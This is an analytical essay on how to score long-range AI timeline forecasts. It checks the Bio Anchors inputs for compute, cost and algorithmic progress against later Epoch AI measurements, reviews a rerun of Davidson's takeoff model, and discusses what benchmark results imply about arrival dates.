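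| Forecaster | Basis of the forecast | Only failures by month 4 | All products, cutoff at 6 months | All products, cutoff at 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informed | Overall distribution of failure times | 1.749 | 0.627 | 1.339 |
| Partly informed | Length of the first part | 0.841 | 0.440 | 0.920 |
| Best informed | Lengths of the first two parts | 0.315 | 0.232 | 0.479 |
| Biased early | First two parts, but expects the third to last half as long as it does on average | 0.237 | 0.275 | 0.558 |
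| Biased late | First two parts, but expects the third to last three times as long | 1.127 | 0.380 | 0.943 |

The best-informed forecaster should score best, since the two biased forecasters have the same information but misuse it. By month 4, about 21% of the products have failed. If the judge scores only those, the forecaster biased towards early dates does better, with 0.237 against 0.315. Products that fail early tend to be ones whose third part was short, so a forecaster who always expects it to be short scores well on them. When the judge includes the other 79% and uses a censored score, the best-informed forecaster leads. Under the censored logarithmic score, the same forecaster leads at both cutoffs.

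The rule that Avati and colleagues proposed also rewards forecasters for shifting probability to early dates. It penalizes them for placing probability after the cutoff if the event has happened by then, but doesn't penalize them for placing too little there if it hasn't. Under this rule, in the simulation with a cutoff at two months, the forecaster biased early scores 0.005 to 0.007 better than the best-informed one.

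Even a proper score can rank imperfect forecasters differently at different cutoffs. With a cutoff at 6 months, the forecaster biased late beats the partly informed one, 0.380 to 0.440. With a cutoff at 12 months, the partly informed forecaster is slightly ahead, 0.920 to 0.943. Knowing the first two parts helps the late-biased forecaster rule out early failures, but its bias hurts its score more as the deadlines get later. The order does not change under the censored logarithmic score, where the late-biased forecaster leads at both cutoffs. Every published AI timeline is surely imperfect, so the one that scores best in 2026 may not score best in 2036.

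Lerch and colleagues call the underlying problem the forecaster's dilemma. If the public examines forecasts only after a catastrophe, then always predicting catastrophe becomes a worthwhile strategy. In their simulation, one forecaster knows everything predictable about a quantity, and another, the "extremist", always adds 2.5 to the first one's forecast. Over all cases, the extremist's average error is about four times as large, 2.51 against 0.64. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist's average error is smaller, 1.16 against 1.35.

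The press celebrated the economists who had predicted the financial crisis of 2008. Judging forecasters by whether they predicted a disaster can have worse consequences than bad journalism. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court sentenced six scientists to prison for failing to warn the public. Higher courts eventually cleared them.

The dilemma is mild when events are easy to predict and severe when they are hard to predict, as AI timelines plainly are. Cotra's median, for example, was about 2050, whereas Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) puts the median of Davidson's model after 2100. Someone who looks back after a surprising AI result to see who predicted it will tend to find people who always expect AI soon. A fair record would also include their earlier wrong forecasts. A judge who scores every forecast made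 by a given date would have to include the one that the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon made in 1965, when he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

### Two invented forecasters

Suppose that at the start of 2022 two people forecast the same event. The early forecaster gives it a probability of 8% in each of the next several years, which makes 40% by the end of 2026. The late forecaster gives it 1% a year, which makes 5%. Their logarithmic penalties are:

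| What the judge knows | Late forecaster | Early forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| No event by the end of 2026 | −ln 0.95 = 0.05 | −ln 0.60 = 0.51 |
| Event in 2030 | −ln 0.01 = 4.6 | −ln 0.08 = 2.5 |

At the end of 2026 the late forecaster leads, but if the event then comes in 2030, the early forecaster wins by a much larger margin. The penalty in the second row is a total that includes the penalty in the first. For example, the early forecaster's 2.5 is the 0.51 from 2026 plus 2.0 for the period after it. The 2.0 is the penalty for giving 2030 a probability of about 13%, which is what the forecaster's original 8% becomes once the first five years have passed without the event.

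The late forecaster's lead in 2026 is weak evidence about who is right. Even if the early forecaster's probabilities are exactly correct, there is a 60% chance that the event will not have happened by the end of 2026, which would put the late forecaster ahead. The scoring rule is still proper, because the late forecaster scores much worse in the other 40% of cases. The expected penalties at that date are about 1.3 for the early forecaster and 1.9 for the late one, but we will see only one outcome.

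Until the event occurs, the penalty depends only on F(c), the probability the forecaster put on the years that have elapsed. A lower F(c) means a smaller penalty, so someone who said "never" has a perfect score of zero. Waiting alone therefore can't show that a forecast is too late. Only the event itself or other interim evidence, such as faster progress than the forecaster had assumed, can do that. When Alexander writes that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, he has to rely on what AI systems have done since the forecast, because the years without the event count slightly in favour of late dates.

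The early forecaster takes longer to overtake the late one under the threshold-weighted CRPS. If the event comes in the middle of 2030 and the cutoff is the end of that year, the late forecaster's penalty is 0.44 years and the early forecaster's is 1.36, because "not yet" was the right answer for eight and a half of the nine years and the late forecaster had said so with more confidence. If both forecasters' yearly rates continue, the early forecaster takes the lead only when the cutoff reaches the beginning of 2032. Taggart and colleagues interpret the threshold-weighted CRPS as the value of a forecast to people who face decisions at various deadlines up to the cutoff, whereas the logarithmic score depends on how much probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The logarithmic score is therefore the better fit for a dispute about who had the date right.

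### What five eventless years do to a wide forecast

Years without the event also change what the forecaster should now expect. The rule is to remove the probability of the elapsed years and scale up the rest:

probability by date d, given no event by c = (F(d) − F(c)) / (1 − F(c))

If the late forecaster's 1% a year extends far enough into the future, the original median is the end of 2071. After five years without the event, the median moves to the middle of 2074, and the chance of the event by the end of 2051 falls from 30% to 26%.

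Davidson's rule, under which a first-year chance of 1/X falls to 1/(X + n) after n failures, applies the same operation to someone who doesn't know how hard the problem is. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, also gives a more general form:

1 / (X + n/v)

The new term, v, is what Davidson calls the number of virtual successes, and it represents how firmly the person held the initial belief. A hundred failures reduce an initial chance of 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,100 if v is 0.1, to 1 in 200 if v is 1, and only to 1 in 110 if v is 10. Davidson preferred values between 0.5 and 1 and mostly used 1, which gives the simpler rule.

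With his central value of X = 300, counting 2021 to 2025 as five more failures on top of the 64 up to 2020 lowers the chance of success in the next year from 1 in 364 to 1 in 369, a relative drop of 1.4%. The chance of success by 2036 falls more, from 4.2% to 2.9%, almost entirely because eleven years remain instead of sixteen. If the yearly chance had stayed at 1 in 364, the chance by 2036 would still have fallen to 3.0%.

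The probability of an event by a fixed date can fall simply because less time remains, and this is easy to mistake for evidence that the event is harder to achieve. In the comments on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, Davidson says that his overall estimate of 8% for AGI by 2036 would become about 4% if one ruled out AGI until the end of 2028. Half of the forecast's sixteen years would also have passed by then, which could account for most of the drop.

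Failure to produce AGI lowers the estimated chance of success more in the versions of the model that measure effort by computation. In these versions, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system, so each tenfold increase is about 231 trials. By Davidson's figures, that amount grew by nearly eighteen orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020. If it grew another thousandfold in five years without producing AGI, the chance of success on the next trial would fall by at most about 15%, which is much more than 1.4% but would hardly refute the forecast.

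Years without the event count heavily only against forecasts that expected it by now. Davidson's reply in the comments gives an example in which a higher initial chance of AGI leads to a lower forecast later. Suppose that in 1956 someone gave a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and put the other 80% on Laplace's rule, which gives an even chance of success in the first year. By 2020, the years without AGI would have raised the probability that it is impossible to 92%, leaving a 1.6% chance of AGI by 2036. If the first-year chance had been 1 in 100 instead, the probability that AGI is impossible would have risen only to 29%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 6.3%.

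Davidson's rule deliberately leaves out what AI systems can do. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson allowed that someone who looked at the state of the field might already be able to rule out AGI before about 2025. That person would have learned nothing new from the absence of AGI over the next five years.

### Whether wide forecasts are unfalsifiable

A critic can object that a forecast spread over a century is compatible with any outcome. The forecaster can point to the early tail if transformative AI comes in 2030, to the late tail if it comes in 2090, and to the probability set aside for its never coming if it never does.

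A forecast that gives every date some probability can be tested by comparing it with rival forecasts. The objection is literally correct, because no arrival date contradicts such a forecast. But no weather contradicts a 70% chance of rain either, and people still criticize weather forecasts. Someone who found the two invented forecasters equally credible in 2022 should, after five years without the event, give the late one a 61% chance of being the better guide. If the event came in 2030, that figure would drop to 11%.

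A wide forecast also gets a penalty when the event falls within its range. A forecaster who puts 1% on each of a hundred years gets a penalty of 4.6, whichever of those years the event comes in. One who puts 10% on each of ten years gets 2.3 if the event falls in that decade, and an infinite penalty if it doesn't. So the wide forecast scores worse than narrower forecasts that were right and better than narrower ones that were wrong, as it should if the forecaster didn't know the date.

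The objection is stronger against the way people use such forecasts. A late, wide forecast scores very well in every year without the event, and its defenders may call this a record of success. But someone who said AI would never arrive would have a penalty of zero, which is better than the late forecaster's 0.05. A forecaster who leaves the event vague can also decide afterwards which of several events counts, and no scoring rule can prevent this. This problem comes from the wording, so a narrow forecast of a vague event would have it too.

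A forecast that comes from a model can also be tested by checking the trends it assumes, which isn't possible with a distribution stated without a model. The trends behind a curve like Cotra's can turn out wrong decades before the date does.

### Why one event cannot establish calibration

Once the event happens, forecasters can be compared by how much probability each gave to its date, and the likelihood ratios between them may be large. This comparison can't establish whether any of them was well calibrated, because calibration is a match between probabilities and frequencies, and a frequency can't be measured from a single event.

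Statisticians check the calibration of date forecasts by looking up F, the probability the forecast gave to the event happening by a given day, on the day each event happened. Over many events, a calibrated forecaster's values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If there is only one event and its value is 0.04, the event came surprisingly early, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see a value that low one time in twenty-five. A value of 0.5 would look better but wouldn't show that the forecaster was calibrated, because forecasters whose distributions are much too narrow or much too wide will sometimes hit their median as well.

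Dividing the forecast into parts does not create more independent tests of it. One arrival date decides all of Karnofsky's probabilities for 2036, 2060 and 2100. Counting the forecasters who did well does not help either, because they are all answering the same question and several of them borrowed one another's inputs.

It takes many cases to show that a forecaster's probabilities are wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of a series of unrelated events that really have a 20% chance. Out of 20 events, the forecaster expects two to happen and the true average is four, a difference that luck could easily produce. Out of 100, the expected counts are 10 and 20, which typically vary by three or four either way, so the error begins to show.

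Taggart and colleagues compared two real flood forecasting systems on the Nepean–Hawkesbury River near Sydney. On more than 81% of the 665 occasions when the systems issued forecasts, the river did not reach even the minor flood level within the seven-day window. There were still enough cases for the censored score to show that one system was better, with an average penalty of 3.3 hours against 3.7. The usual test for such a difference compares it with how much the gap between the two systems varies from one forecast to the next, which can't be measured with only one event.

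Evidence that an AI forecaster is well calibrated therefore has to come from other questions, ideally many short-term ones whose outcomes do not depend on each other. Even a good record on those would only partly carry over to long-range forecasts, because someone who forecasts next year well may have little idea of what will happen in forty years.

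## Checking the forecasts of compute, cost and algorithmic progress

Six years of data now exist on the three trends in Cotra's model: spending, the price of computation and algorithmic progress. Most of the data come from Epoch AI, which keeps a database of thousands of AI models with estimates of the computation and money used to train them.

The table compares the inputs Cotra chose in 2020 with the latest measurements. Her costs are in 2020 dollars. The outcomes for cost and total computation come from Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. As of September 2026, Grok 4's training run was still the largest that Epoch AI knew of.

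| Input | Cotra's forecast | Outcome by late 2026 | Source of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025, $1.4 billion in 2026 | About $490 million | Epoch AI |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025, rising 1.32 times a year | About 10¹⁸ for Grok 4, with chips improving 1.35 times a year | Epoch AI |
| Length of training runs | No separate forecast | Rising 1.4 times a year | Epoch AI |
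| FLOP in the largest training run | 4 × 10²⁶ in 2025, 7.5 × 10²⁶ in 2026 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI |
| Gain from better algorithms | 1.2 to 1.4 times a year, up to a ceiling | About 3 times a year (range 2 to 6) | Epoch AI |

Cotra got the size of the largest run almost exactly right and the rate of algorithmic progress badly wrong.

### The size of the largest run

The close match on size is partly luck, because two errors offset each other. Epoch AI estimated the cost of training Grok 4 in two ways and got $490 million both times. That is about $400 million in 2020 dollars, well under half of Cotra's forecast for 2025. But each of those dollars bought about three times as much computation as she had expected.

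Her price trend had nearly the right slope, so the starting level was probably too low. The slope is uncertain because it depends on which years and chips analysts compare, and some estimates are as high as a factor of 1.6 per year.

Comparing growth rates can make Cotra's record on computation look worse than it is, because her spending and price trends start in 2025. Those trends multiply to only 1.9 times a year, while Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. But Cotra expected a rapid scale-up before 2025, as Epoch AI's guide to her report explains. The largest run would have had to grow about fivefold a year to get from AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP to 4 × 10²⁶ in five years. If she started from the bigger, unpublished runs that she guessed already existed in 2020, the growth was between three and four times a year.

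The forecast of slow growth after 2025 has hardly been tested. If the fivefold trend had continued from Grok 4, someone would have finished a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the middle of 2026, more than three times Cotra's figure for that year. No such run is publicly known, but her forecast included undisclosed runs, so the largest known run gives only a lower bound. A chart by Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database up to July 2026, shows that the most expensive known run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023.

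Training runs have also become longer. Cotra had no separate input for length, but her "spending" includes it, because it is the cost of the computation in one run, and a run that lasts twice as long on the same chips costs twice as much. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander lists length as a factor that Cotra ignored, but it is a separate factor only if spending means the price of the chips and data centres, as it does in his version.

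Length does matter for future growth, because developers have a reason to stop extending their runs. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. A run that begins T years before that date has longer to compute if T is large, but it uses the chips and algorithms of its starting date. If those improve at a continuous rate g, the effective compute of the run is proportional to

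T × e^(−gT)

which is greatest when T = 1/g. With algorithms improving 3 times a year and chips 1.35 times, g is ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI gives the same length and expects runs to reach it around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. Once they stop getting longer, growth will slow unless developers add chips faster.

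### One training run or a whole budget

AI companies spend far more on computation than their largest training run costs. CIO's *Final training of AI models is a fraction of their total cost* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI spent about 10% of a $5 billion research and development budget on final training runs. According to Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, the money also pays for experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that the company never releases, among other things. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure, including the cost of serving customers, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, compared with $433 million in 2023.

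Cotra forecast that a project could afford to spend $1.4 billion on a single training run in 2026. Anthropic's yearly bill of $40 billion is nearly thirty times that, and Grok 4 cost between a quarter and a third of it, but neither number measures what a project could afford. A project can afford at least what the largest run cost, but it can't put its whole budget into one run. If Anthropic put a tenth of its yearly bill into a single run, it would spend $4 billion, about three times Cotra's figure. So projects can probably afford more than she forecast, even though the largest known run cost less.

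### Why the algorithmic forecast was too low

Cotra's main source was an image-recognition study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They took six models from 2012 to 2019 and trained each one until it recognised images as well as AlexNet, the best model of 2012. The newest needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet. The computation required therefore halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew 1.7 times a year. Hernandez and Brown also cited a similar trend in linear programming, a much older branch of computing, where the time to solve a standard set of problems on fixed hardware halved every 13 months for 21 years.

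Cotra then slowed the trend to a halving every 2 to 3.5 years, or gains of 1.4 to 1.2 times a year. She gave two reasons, which Alexander quotes. Researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, but no one can directly reduce the cost of a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She added that there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment and that some readers would want to adjust the other way.

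Small differences in yearly rates compound into large ones over six years. Cotra's rate of 1.41 times a year gives a total gain of 8 times, the study's rate of 1.7 gives about 22, and Epoch AI's estimate of 3 gives about 730. If Cotra had used the study's rate unchanged, her forecast would still have been too low by a factor of about thirty. Most of the error therefore came from the study, and the rest came from her adjustment to it.

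Alexander's explanation is that the speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet had become easy by 2019, so researchers had made most of the available savings on that task, but large savings remained at the frontier. Even for image recognition, the rate depends on how researchers measure it. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (2022), found that the compute needed halved every nine months, a 2.5-fold reduction a year.

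Cotra also assumed a limit on total algorithmic progress for each anchor. This limit gets much less attention than the assumed rate of progress, but it affects the forecast date just as much.

| Anchor | Assumed halving time | Ceiling on the total gain | Years to reach the ceiling at the assumed rate | Years at 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 100 | 23 | 4 |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 100 | 20 | 4 |
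| Genome | 3 years | 1,000 | 30 | 6 |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 1,000 | 20 | 6 |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 10,000 | 27 | 8 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 100,000 | 33 | 10 |

If Epoch AI's estimated rate of algorithmic progress is right and applies to transformative models, that progress passed the two lowest ceilings in 2024 and will pass the next two in 2027.

The ceiling on algorithmic progress can determine whether a faster rate changes the forecast date. With the medium-horizon anchor, the requirement starts at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP and can't fall below 3 × 10³¹. On Cotra's spending and price trends, a project can afford 3 × 10³¹ FLOP in about 2044. If the ceiling is a hard stop, even her slow rate reaches it by then, so a threefold improvement each year leaves the date at 2044. Without the ceiling, the faster rate brings the date forward to about 2032 on the same trends, but algorithms would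 have to be about 500,000 times better by then than in 2020.

Alexander writes that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to today's expectations. That is right only if the correction also removes the ceilings.

### How well anyone can measure algorithmic progress

The range around Epoch AI's figure, from 2 to 6 times a year, compounds over six years to a gain of between 64 and about 47,000 times. Most estimates of this kind rest on *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023, instead of retraining old systems as Hernandez and Brown had done. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

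Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues challenged how researchers interpret such estimates in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The earlier work implied that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations in small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature contributed less than another factor of 10. Even a combined hundredfold gain over eleven years would mean efficiency grew by a factor of only 1.5 a year, close to Cotra's fastest rate.

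They then compared designs at different scales and found that much of the missing gain came from switching from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of computation. Including this effect let them account for a nearly 7,000-fold gain at the scale of leading models. So there may be no single rate of algorithmic progress that applies to models of every size.

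Cotra's forecast uses the algorithms of 2020 as its baseline, and those already included the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Correcting her forecast with an average that starts in 2012 therefore counts part of an earlier advance as progress since 2020. The true gain since 2020 could be well below 730, at least for the period that these studies cover.

More recent evidence, however, suggests that algorithmic progress has sped up. The study by Ho and colleagues ends in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. METR's figures for Anthropic imply that algorithmic progress there has perhaps doubled in speed, which would turn a rate of 3 times a year into 9, since each year would bring two years' worth of gains.

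Prices for using AI are an even less reliable guide. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the level. Those figures can't be used in Cotra's model, because they combine the effects of cheaper chips, smaller models and competition between sellers, and because they cover using a model rather than training it.

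### How far the miss moves the date

The model's medium-horizon anchor is about twelve orders of magnitude above the largest training runs of 2020. At a constant rate of growth in effective compute, the time needed to cross that distance is

years = 12 / log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, but it actually grew 10.7 times a year. Starting from 2020, the crossing takes about 22 years at 3.6 times a year, which gives 2042, and about 12 years at 10.7, which gives 2032.

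The lower rate, 3.6 times a year, is somewhat higher than Cotra's own trends after 2025, which multiply to between 2.3 and 2.6 depending on the anchor. John Crox, who reran Davidson's later model in 2025, gives 2.5 as that model's original rate. At 2.5 the crossing takes 30 years and ends in 2050, which happens to be Cotra's rounded median. The 3.6 may average in the faster growth that she expected before 2025. Alexander also uses 3.6 for the measured growth of physical computation, excluding gains from algorithms, so the two rates are easy to confuse.

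Estimates of the actual rate differ as well, mainly because estimates of growth in physical computation differ. Epoch AI measured yearly growth in chip speed (1.41 times), the number of chips (1.69) and training time (1.53), which multiply to about 3.6. A direct fit to training computation gives 4.2, which differs from 3.6 because the database doesn't have all three components for every model. In another analysis, Epoch AI recommends 4 to 5. Multiplying these estimates by 3 a year for algorithmic progress gives roughly 11 to 15, and Crox used 12. The choice of rate changes the crossing time by less than two years.

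The assumption that growth will continue at this pace matters far more. The online essay *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that the largest training systems would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030 if present growth continued. It argues that nobody is likely to pay the second amount unless AI becomes much more capable first. Once budgets stop rising, computation grows only as chips get cheaper, and its growth falls from 3.55 times a year to 1.4. The computing power of training systems might grow 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, then take another 22 years to grow by the same factor.

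Suppose effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year until 2028, and growth in physical computation then slows to a factor of 1.4 a year. If algorithms continue to improve by a factor of 3 a year, effective compute will grow by the full twelve orders of magnitude by 2034. If algorithmic progress also slows to a factor of 1.4 a year, this will take until about 2041.

Algorithmic progress might slow too, because researchers need computation to find and test new ideas. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among innovations that took significant resources to develop, the computation required doubled each year. Barnett nevertheless concluded that limits on computation alone would probably not slow innovation dramatically.

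The data for late 2026 show no clear slowdown at the leading companies. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on computation is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of only about 2.5 a year since 2024. A few companies can outgrow the whole market only by taking a larger share of it. In its analysis of those shares, Epoch AI expects the leading companies' growth to depend more on total chip production within a few years. The slowdown that Cotra forecast for after 2025 may still come, but later than predicted.

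### The rerun of Davidson's model

Davidson extended Cotra's approach in the *Takeoff speeds report* (2023). In his model, AI systems take over a growing share of the research that improves AI, which speeds up progress before full automation, the point at which AI could profitably do any task that people were doing in 2020. Crox reran the model with two changes, which together moved the date of full automation from about 2040 to about 2030, and reported the effect of each change separately.

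| Inputs | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's originals | About 2040 |
| Epoch AI's measured growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Crox's estimate of current automation | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |
| Average of three scenarios with both changes | About 2030 |

The measured growth rates alone bring the date forward by five or six years, about half of the total shift. Using only Epoch AI's numbers gives late 2034, not the 2030 result that Alexander attributes to them.

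The other change rests on Crox's guess that the best models of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He put their effective compute at about 10²⁷ FLOP, measured against the algorithms of 2022. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% automation takes six more orders of magnitude. Counting up from the 2024 models, Crox got a requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP for full automation, where Davidson had used 10³⁶.

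Crox cited some evidence for the 2.5%, including tests in which AI models matched researchers who had worked for about four hours. But no one had measured the share of research tasks that AI could do, and he called this the more debatable of the two changes. He considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable and warned that 0.25% or 15% would change the result substantially. The six orders of magnitude are also an assumption. This half of the shift therefore comes from a new estimate of the requirement, which a better measurement of a trend can't confirm.

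His three scenarios put full automation in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and in 2035. The 2026 scenario is almost certainly wrong, because as of December 2026 no AI system can do every task in the economy. The 2035 scenario assumes that algorithms improve by a factor of only 1.5 a year, to reflect critics' view that Epoch AI's method counts the benefits of larger models as algorithmic progress.

Alexander gives 2043 as the date from Davidson's model, not 2040. The later date may be the median of many runs with varied inputs, and the earlier one the result of the single run with central inputs that Crox took as his baseline. The three-year difference is small compared with the effect of the guess about automation.

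### Fixed numbers for uncertain trends

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model depended mainly on one assumption, that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computation, would continue. If computation becomes cheap enough, a project can eventually afford any of the anchors, even the largest. Alexander replies that this was one of many background assumptions and has hardly mattered so far. The data since 2020 support him. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper chips account for only about an eighth of the growth in effective compute over that period, and spending and algorithms account for most of the rest.

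Nostalgebraist's argument is stronger for later decades. On Cotra's trends from 2025 to her median date of 2052, cheaper computation adds 3.3 orders of magnitude of compute and higher spending adds 2.7. After that, spending can grow only as fast as the economy, so falling prices account for most of the growth in compute until they reach their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar.

Nostalgebraist objected, almost as an aside, that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers and that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things". This criticism has held up better than any other. Cotra had studied brains and evolution in detail but had barely researched the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, which could move the result by decades.

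Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, pointed out a related problem, that the model is overconfident because it uses a single value for each of its trends in prices and algorithms. He also expected algorithms to improve faster than she had assumed, but he had two more years of data.

A simple calculation shows roughly how much uncertainty the fixed values leave out. Suppose the distance is exactly twelve orders of magnitude, physical computation grows by a factor of 1.87 a year, as in Cotra's later trend, and there is no ceiling. If algorithms improve by a factor of 1.2 a year, the crossing takes 34 years. If they improve by a factor of 3 a year, it takes 16. The results differ by 18 years even though the calculation assumes no uncertainty about the requirement.

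A distribution over the rate of algorithmic progress would have given more probability to both early and late dates. It might not have given much to a threefold improvement per year, since the only detailed study Cotra had found implied a factor of 1.7 and she had reasons to go lower. But it would have shown how much the forecast depended on that rate, and so where more research was worth doing.

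### From wrong inputs to a wrong date

If algorithms have improved threefold each year since 2020, a run the size of Grok 4 that used the algorithms of late 2026 would amount to about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP of effective compute. On Cotra's medium-horizon trends, a project would reach that level in about 2030, so progress is about four years ahead of her schedule. With Epoch AI's range of twofold to sixfold improvement each year, it is between two and eight years ahead.

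If growth now returned to the rates Cotra assumed, a four-year lead would move a median of 2052 only to 2048. A median in the early 2030s requires a further forecast, which may be right: that the fast growth will continue, that her ceilings are wrong, or that a transformative model needs less computation than she thought.

No one has observed how much computation a transformative model requires. Her model gives about an 8% chance that 2030's level of effective compute is enough. If the world already has that much and no transformative model exists, the lowest requirements have become less likely. Faster algorithms therefore bring the forecast date forward but, as long as nothing transformative appears, also count slightly against the low anchors. The second effect is small because removing 8% of a distribution does not move its median far. It is also uncertain because a project may not have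 used its computation as the anchor assumes.

Readers can't tell from a plausible output which input was wrong. Crox got about 2030 by changing both the growth rates and the requirement, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo got a similar median from Cotra's model by changing the requirement alone. With the correct requirement and growth rates, the model might give an earlier date than either of them found, or a later one if growth slows.

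Fast growth also makes the choice of anchor less important, as long as the growth continues. The lifetime and evolution anchors are thirteen orders of magnitude apart. Growth of 2.5 times a year takes about 33 years to cover that gap, while growth of 10.7 times a year takes about 13.

Errors in the inputs could still offset one another, as they did for the size of the largest run. Suppose a transformative model needs 10³⁸ FLOP, ten times the median for the long-horizon anchor. Suppose also that effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year until 2028, after which spending stays flat and chips and algorithms each improve by a factor of 1.4 a year. A project could then afford the training in about 2050. Cotra's median would be right even though her algorithmic rate, her ceilings, her spending trend and her central estimate of the requirement were all wrong. The trend data can't rule this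 out, so evidence about the requirement has to come from what AI systems can do with the computation they already have.

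## What benchmark results say about the arrival date

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method. Benchmarks provide much of the public evidence about what AI systems can do with current amounts of computation, and therefore about how much more a transformative model might need. Scores have risen faster than most people forecast in 2022. Whether that should move someone's arrival date earlier depends on how fast they would have expected scores to rise if transformative AI were coming late.

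### Weighing a milestone

A milestone supports an early date only in so far as it was more probable under early arrival than under late arrival. For a milestone M,

odds of early arrival after M = odds before M × P(M | early) / P(M | late)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. If the milestone does not appear by its date, the ratio is (1 − P(M | early)) / (1 − P(M | late)) instead.

Suppose someone thinks early and late arrival equally likely, and considers three milestones that might be reached within three years.

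| Milestone | Probability if early | Probability if late | Likelihood ratio | Belief in early arrival if reached | Belief in early arrival if missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected much more under early arrival | 30% | 5% | 6 | 86% | 42% |
| Expected either way | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 53% | 33% |
| Unexpected either way | 6% | 5% | 1.2 | 55% | 50% |

Reaching the first milestone raises this person's estimate from 50% to 86%. Reaching the second raises it only to 53%, because both views predicted it. Failing to reach it would change the estimate much more. The third would make headlines but barely change the estimate. A surprising result shows that people forecast the benchmark badly, which doesn't by itself mean that AI will arrive early.

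The updated probability also depends on the starting probability. Cotra originally gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2036. A likelihood ratio of 6 would raise that to 51%, while the smaller ratio for the milestone that was likely under both views would raise it from 15% to about 17%.

Ratios from several milestones can be multiplied only if the milestones are independent given the arrival date. Four such results with a ratio of 2 each would give a combined ratio of 16. But if one better training method produced all four, the combined ratio stays close to 2. Benchmark scores tend to rise together, so beating many benchmarks is weaker evidence than it would be if the scores were independent.

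Estimating the probabilities under late arrival is the hard part, because people rarely write them down in advance and, once a milestone has passed, can easily believe they always expected it.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 recorded many such expectations before the recent progress. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to answer questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The organisers wanted to know whether people who disagreed could persuade one another, and whether those who were accurate about the short run tended to hold particular views about the long run. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

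Four of them concerned AI benchmarks or competitions. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
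| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave the Olympiad outcome 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. This likelihood ratio compares the two groups as forecasters of benchmarks. To draw conclusions about arrival dates, a judge needs to know how probable a gold medal in 2025 was if transformative AI is coming in 2035, and how probable if it is coming in 2080.

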